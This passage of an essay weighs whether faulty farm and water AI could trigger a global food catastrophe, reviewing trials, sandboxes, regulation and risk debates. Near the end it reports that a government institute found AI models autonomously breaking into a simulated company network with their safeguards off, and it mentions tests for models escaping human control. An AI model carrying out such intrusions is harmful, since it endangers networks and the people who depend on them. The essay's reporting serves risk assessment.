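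The monsoon forecast is also a real case of one system guiding a huge number of farms. If it had been badly wrong, millions of people might have planted at the wrong time. The team reduced this risk by testing seven models on nearly 60 past monsoon seasons, then combining the best two with over a century of Indian rainfall records. The forecasts gave odds rather than a single date. Precision Development's *Scaling farmers' access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts* describes an earlier, smaller pilot in 2024 with 9.45 million farmers. One of the two models, Google's NeuralGCM, is due to spread to 30 countries within two years, according to *India's AI monsoon predictions inspire investment*, so many more farmers will soon depend on it.

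Results for farming advice are more modest. In *The impact of digital agricultural extension service*, Cole, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) studied 13,675 rice farmers in eastern India, giving a randomly chosen group earlier access to a digital advice service. Those with earlier access knew more, followed more of the recommended practices and harvested slightly more rice. A trial in India and Kenya, *Impacts of personalized picture-based crop advisories* (2024), compared advice based on photographs of a farmer's own crop with generic advice. The personal advice did not produce significantly better results, which weakens one of the main arguments for chatbots, that they can tailor advice to each user.

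Nobody has good evidence yet of how AI chatbots affect smallholders' harvests, but two randomised trials should provide some, and a third covers fertiliser spending.

- *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* covers 600 villages in Kenya and will measure farmers' knowledge, their use of recommended practices, yields and household income.
- *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* covers 317 villages and runs until the end of 2027.
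- *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty* covers 240 maize-growing villages in Nigeria and will measure fertiliser spending and yields. All the farmers can use the AI adviser, so the trial compares four groups that have it, not farmers with and without it.

The trials in Kenya and Ethiopia can show whether the average farmer gains. They are much less likely to detect the Perspective's main concern, a fault that occurs once in ten years and affects every user at once.

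### Data cooperatives, sandboxes and moratoria

To improve the data, Tzachor and his co-authors recommend common standards and data cooperatives, which are platforms owned by the farmers who supply the data. The Ag Data Coalition, an American example, stores farmers' records and lets the farmers decide who may use them. A cooperative also has to set a price for its data. Farmers deserve payment when a company profits from their data, but high fees would shut out projects that make no money. One option is to charge only commercial users.

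Sharing data has proved difficult even among partners. The teams in Kenya and Bihar had the same funder and tried a shared data platform, but a lack of standards and staff time hindered them, and some partners worried about losing their position.

The Perspective proposes countering narrow optimisation by bringing ecologists and rural anthropologists into AI laboratories, consulting farmers without internet access, and assessing a system's environmental and social effects before its release. Americans who work on AI and food made some similar requests at meetings in early 2025. UC Davis's *Cultivating Ethical & Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in US Food Systems* lists careful handling of data, design that involves users, and consistent state and federal rules.

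The main proposal for addressing the dangers of scale is a digital sandbox, part physical and part simulated, where developers would try new systems, invite friendly hackers to attack them and share anonymous records of what failed. One of the Perspective's examples is the Hands Free Hectare, where Harper Adams University in England tests autonomous farm machines. Governments could lend public land and grant temporary exemptions from their rules. Systems that did well would move to wider use in stages, and public bodies would have the power to impose a moratorium on any that looked too dangerous.

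The competition in Nebraska worked much like a sandbox. A similar trial of Wu's spraying plan would have killed a small patch of sesame instead of 10 hectares. But a trial at one site cannot reproduce what happens when thousands of farms depend on the same server. Releasing updates in stages and being able to reverse them quickly probably matter more for that risk.

Collis and colleagues advise developers to do nearly the opposite and deploy early, because real users reveal problems that testing misses. Tzachor and his co-authors have some sympathy with this view, and warn that risk assessment must not stifle innovation in something as important as food. But early release exposes farmers to the developer's mistakes. A vague answer about when to plant beans does little harm, while a wrong herbicide can cost a farmer a year's income. Developers could therefore release general advice early and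 hold back pesticide recommendations until agronomists have checked them.

### Water

Richards, Tzachor, Avin and Fenner made a similar argument about drinking water and sewage in *Rewards, risks and responsible deployment of artificial intelligence in water systems* (2023). About a quarter of the world's people lack clean water and about half lack sanitation services. AI could help utilities run treatment plants, manage demand and respond to emergencies. But a design error, a malfunction or a cyberattack could compromise a whole system. Failures could also spread between water, power and farming, because pumps need electricity and many power stations and farms need water.

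The four researchers make three recommendations:

- fill the gaps in basic infrastructure and digital skills;
- set up institutional, software and hardware safeguards that make AI trustworthy;
- decide which uses come first by weighing their benefits and risks systematically.

A fault can cause harm in fewer steps in water supply than in farming, because one utility may supply an entire city. It would affect many cities at once only if their utilities shared something, such as a vendor.

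How soon these risks could matter depends on how much utilities and regulators use AI. In *Diving into AI?*, Borgomeo, Holmes and colleagues (2026) found few AI tools for water quality that had moved from research into working use. Researchers had paid far more attention to algorithms than to whether regulators could trust and explain the results. But the amount of data is growing fast, and England will install at least 40,000 new sensors around sewage works and storm overflows. The Perspective describes badly calibrated sensors as one way a disaster could start, but Borgomeo and colleagues note that machine learning can also detect faulty or drifting sensors.

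The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in the supply of water, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include farming, so an app that recommends herbicides is not high-risk merely because a farmer's crop depends on it. The duties for water were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

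## Whether such failures could become a global catastrophe

In their 2022 Perspective, Tzachor and his colleagues call global agriculture a safety-critical system and warn of large-scale crop failures and of faults that cascade faster than people can respond. They do not predict a global catastrophe or claim that such a failure could kill a large part of humanity. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'* comes a little closer to that claim, warning that accidents in infrastructure run by machine learning "could result in huge loss of human life". It does not explain how one accident would spread around the world.

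The group's other work supplies most of the missing steps. Avin and colleagues treat food supply as a critical system and describe how computer networks could spread damage worldwide. The Perspective adds that a fault in shared software could make many farms fail together. Together, these ideas suggest that ordinary farm software could in principle set off a global catastrophe. This argument is pieced together from separate works, and the researchers might not accept every step.

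### The near-term and the long-term

In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argue that AI's immediate problems and its more distant dangers are connected. Policies and collaborations set up now could affect how later, much more powerful systems turn out, so researchers worried about the distant future have reason to follow present debates. Researchers who study present problems could in turn use the forecasting and contingency planning done by those who study the long term.

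Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, find that people use the labels "near-term" and "long-term" for four different things:

- capabilities, or whether the concern is about current AI or much more advanced AI;
- impacts, or whether the effects come soon or far in the future;
- certainty, or how well anyone understands the problem;
- extremity, or how large the harm could be.

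These are all matters of degree, and they need not go together. A shared fault in farm software involves current AI, but its effects are uncertain and might be extreme, so neither label fits it. Prunkl and Whittlestone worry that researchers overlook such cases, especially the lasting effects of AI that already exists. They say most of their own research falls in this area.

The labels also cause misunderstandings. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni responded to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was about whether work on the problem today is important and likely to succeed.

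Their scheme allows for concerns about farm software, but it cannot show that a catastrophe is likely. The likelihood depends on what ordinary AI can do to the systems around it.

### Can ordinary AI contribute to a catastrophe?

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, think present-day AI already adds to the danger by weakening societies. They argue that it can act as a risk factor, the philosopher Toby Ord's term for something that may not destroy humanity's prospects itself but makes a catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond. War between great powers is the usual example. In AI's case, the algorithms behind social media spread false information, which could make people less willing to follow health advice in a pandemic. Competition over AI could also raise tensions between nuclear powers.

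These paths involve politics and information rather than farming. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen map them in a diagram that shows relations between states affecting five of the six sources of existential risk. They acknowledge that the diagram has no numbers and that any ranking based on it is "speculative at best".

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes how such damage could build up. She contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent machine, with an accumulative one, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken a society's ability to recover until one more shock causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, where emissions that each seem minor add up to a large total.

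Her main example is a thought experiment set in 2040. Fake images and personalised propaganda have ruined public debate, automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs, and networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids. Each problem makes the others harder to deal with. A failed harvest would do much more harm in that world than in a stable one, so farm software could contribute to a collapse that it would never cause alone.

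Kasirzadeh does not say how much disruption is too much, so her idea is hard to test. She allows for partial recoveries but assumes that fragility grows overall. Societies sometimes become sturdier after a failure, however. Farmers who lose a crop to a bad update may change supplier or keep a manual backup, and so be less exposed the next time.

Other writers see the danger in far more capable machines. Bostrom worries about a superintelligence with the wrong goals. Ord, as quoted by Kasirzadeh, holds that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, told CNN that the ethical concerns raised by the researcher Timnit Gebru were not "existentially serious" in the way that his own were. These views don't rule out harm from ordinary AI, which could still raise existential risk indirectly, as what Ord calls a risk factor.

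AI companies' safety tests largely follow this second way of thinking. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) reports that they typically check whether a model could help people make weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks or escape human control. An app that schedules irrigation would pass all three tests. But Chin also describes disasters in which every part seems to work as intended and small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw, such as when a supply chain is run so efficiently that a minor disruption makes it collapse. Testing one model alone would not reveal that danger, because it depends on what people have connected the model to.

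A third group thinks that present harms deserve attention for their own sake and that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from them. Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, called superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today" (quoted in Baum 2016). *Nature*'s editors similarly called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive in an editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar*. On this view, a farmer like Wu, who lost his sesame crop by following a chatbot's advice, has suffered a serious harm whether or not anything similar could happen to the whole world.

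*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds little support for the claim that concern about existential risk distracts from AI's present problems. Politicians still deal with those problems because voters care about them, and companies do so to protect their reputations. Some distraction remains possible, and research funders might behave differently from politicians.

People who disagree about whether such failures could become a global catastrophe can still support the same rules. *Bridging the gap* borrows a legal idea, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people accept a measure without agreeing on the reasons for it. Releasing farm software in stages would be a good candidate, since one supporter may want to protect farmers' incomes and another to keep a fault from spreading across a continent.

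Someone concerned with the average farmer would probably start by improving the AI's advice, while someone who fears a catastrophe would first ask how many farms depend on the same supplier, even if its advice is excellent.

### From a regional failure to a global one

Farming is a critical system, so it easily meets the first of Avin and colleagues' conditions. The condition of worldwide spread is much harder to meet. They point out that a regional crop failure would fall far short of a global catastrophic risk. The Perspective's example of over-fertilised monocultures describes large-scale crop failures, but not their spread around the world.

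The same farming software can be used in several countries, but a fault in it affects only the vendor's customers, and perhaps only those growing a certain crop. Differences in season can also help limit the damage. If a wrong spraying plan ruins crops in the northern summer, farmers in the southern hemisphere have months to hear about it before they spray their own.

Damage could also spread through trade. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) describes the food trade as able to absorb small shocks but increasingly vulnerable to large ones. Five countries (China, the United States, India, Russia and Brazil) grow most of the world's wheat, maize, rice and soya beans. If the United States stopped exporting, importers would compete for what was left, and other exporters might hold back supplies. A failure on American farms could therefore cause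 hunger in countries where nobody uses the software.

The remaining condition is that people fail to prevent or contain the damage. A software fault is much easier to contain than the dust cloud from an asteroid impact, because a vendor can withdraw an update and farmers can ignore an app. To cause a catastrophe, the fault would have to do its damage before anyone understood it, or do damage that lasted after they had.

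### How much food a faulty system would have to steer

Tzachor co-wrote *It's time to consider global catastrophic food failures* (Wescombe, Garcia Martínez and colleagues, 2025), which defines a **global catastrophic food failure** as a food crisis that starts quickly, lasts several years, reduces the world's food supply by 5–10 percent or more, and overwhelms the usual ways of coping.

Nobody knows how much damage a fault would do, so this rough calculation is only an illustration. Suppose a fault cuts output by 30 percent on all the land that the system steers, and farms elsewhere produce as much as before. The global loss is then 30 percent of that land's share of world food output. A 5 percent loss would require a share of about 17 percent (5 ÷ 0.30), and a 10 percent loss would require about 33 percent.

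| Fall in output on the land the system steers | Share of world output needed for a 5% loss | Share needed for a 10% loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 100% |
| 30% | 17% | 33% |
| 60% | 8% | 17% |
| 100% | 5% | 10% |

Wheat, maize, rice and soya beans provide about 60 percent of the world's calories. If the system handled only these crops, it would have to steer about 28 percent of them, measured in calories, to reach the lower threshold.

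No known farm AI comes close to this. India's monsoon forecast went to 38 million farmers in 2025. If each has one farm, they have about 7 percent of the world's farms. They probably grow a smaller share of its food, since most of their farms are small. Farmers also use the forecast for only a few decisions, such as when to plant. Even if those farms grew a full 7 percent of the world's food and lost 30 percent of it because of a wrong forecast, the world would lose about 2 percent of its food.

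Counting the farms that use each vendor's AI could understate the risk, though. Large commercial farms are likely to adopt AI first, so a vendor with relatively few customers could influence the production of a great deal of food if it served most of the large farms in two or three big exporting countries. Regulators would learn more from the tonnes of food that depend on each vendor, but nobody seems to publish that figure.

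Even losing 5 percent of the world's grain harvest would not be enough to cause a global catastrophe, because the world can make up a shortfall. If grain stores hold a quarter of a year's consumption, covering the loss for a year would use up a fifth of them. People could also eat some of the grain that now goes to animals or into fuel, and higher prices would encourage other farmers to plant more. These measures would be less effective in practice, because countries with full stores may refuse to sell and the poorest people may not be able to afford the grain.

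The requirement that the loss last several years is probably the hardest part of the definition to meet. Once people discover a fault, they can stop using the system and plant normally the next season. Lasting harm would require something like damaged soil or a fault that stayed hidden, and a loss of 30 percent is hard to miss. Farmers might blame a loss of 3 percent on the weather for years, but a fault of that size could not reduce the world's food supply by 5 percent even if every farm used the system.

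Farm software looks more dangerous when its failure adds to another loss of food. Jehn and colleagues cite an estimated 80 percent chance that simultaneous bad harvests in several major regions will cut world yields by at least 10 percent at some point this century, though they call such numbers highly uncertain. If bad weather had already cut the world's food supply by 8 percent, a software fault that took another 2 percent would bring the loss to 10 percent. This is a small-scale version of Kasirzadeh's argument, and the software could be far less widely used than it would have to be to cause a disaster alone.

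Wescombe and colleagues mostly expect causes other than AI to trigger a food failure. Their abstract lists volcanic eruptions, nuclear war, asteroids, simultaneous harvest failures, the collapse of the Atlantic currents that warm Europe, and disruption to trade and farm supplies. They report forecasts that put the chance of a large eruption, a nuclear war and the collapse of the currents at more than 10 percent each this century. The abstract doesn't mention AI. Their summary for ALLFED, a group that works on feeding people after disasters, mentions it only in a list with war, volcanoes and pandemics.

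Even a food failure of this size might not count as a global catastrophe, depending on the definition. Chin's threshold is several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order, and a few years of high food prices could plausibly kill that many people. But several million is less than 0.1 percent of humanity, and Cremades suggests a threshold of roughly a quarter, which would require a disaster hundreds of times deadlier.

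### Hacking as a way to spread the damage

An accident usually affects only one vendor's customers, but attackers can target several vendors at once. In 2018, Avin and colleagues listed cyberattacks among the ways damage could spread worldwide. A serious attack still required skilled people then, but AI can now do much of their work.

On 1 December 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. The two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. In April, the institute had reported the first success by any model against a much easier network. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

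The models had some advantages. The institute had switched off their safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Breaking into one network 12 times is also weak evidence of how many of a thousand different companies' networks the models would break into. But cost is no longer much of an obstacle, since trying all thousand at $200 an attempt would cost $200,000. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says organisations must reassess their resilience, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*.

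Given these results, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's 2022 view that AI's effect on cybersecurity mattered for existential risk only through relations between states seems dated. If a model can break into a well-protected network for the price of a restaurant meal, small groups matter too. But defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses first, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen noted that AI is good at monitoring networks and spotting intruders.

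An attacker who wanted to cause a famine would have better targets than farm software. Jehn and colleagues list globally coordinated cyberattacks among the possible causes of what they call global catastrophic infrastructure loss. In this scenario, which could happen even if no farmer used AI, electricity grids fail around the world, factories stop making fertiliser, pesticides and fuel, and harvests shrink once stocks run out. Wescombe and colleagues estimate that disruption to trade and farm supplies could cut crop production by up to 40 percent.

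Jehn and colleagues modelled what such a loss would do to the wheat trade, using 2022 data. In their model, most countries lost between a quarter and half of their imports. In a comparable scenario, where soot from a nuclear war between India and Pakistan darkened the sky, most lost at least half.

In the model, a country's exports fall by the same percentage as its harvest, which may be too optimistic. For example, if a country grows 100 tonnes of wheat, eats 80 and exports 20, a 30 percent fall in its harvest would cut its modelled exports to 14 tonnes. But the country would have only 70 tonnes, less than its people eat, and its government might well ban exports altogether.

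However, the scenario assumes that the world stops making farm supplies for so long that stocks run out, which is extreme. Power companies would start working to restore the grid on the first day, and no cyberattack so far has caused anything similar.

Few attackers would want to cause a global catastrophe. Criminals who demand ransoms need victims who can still pay, so they have good reason to stop well short of a worldwide blackout. But if they use a self-copying worm, it may spread further than they intended.
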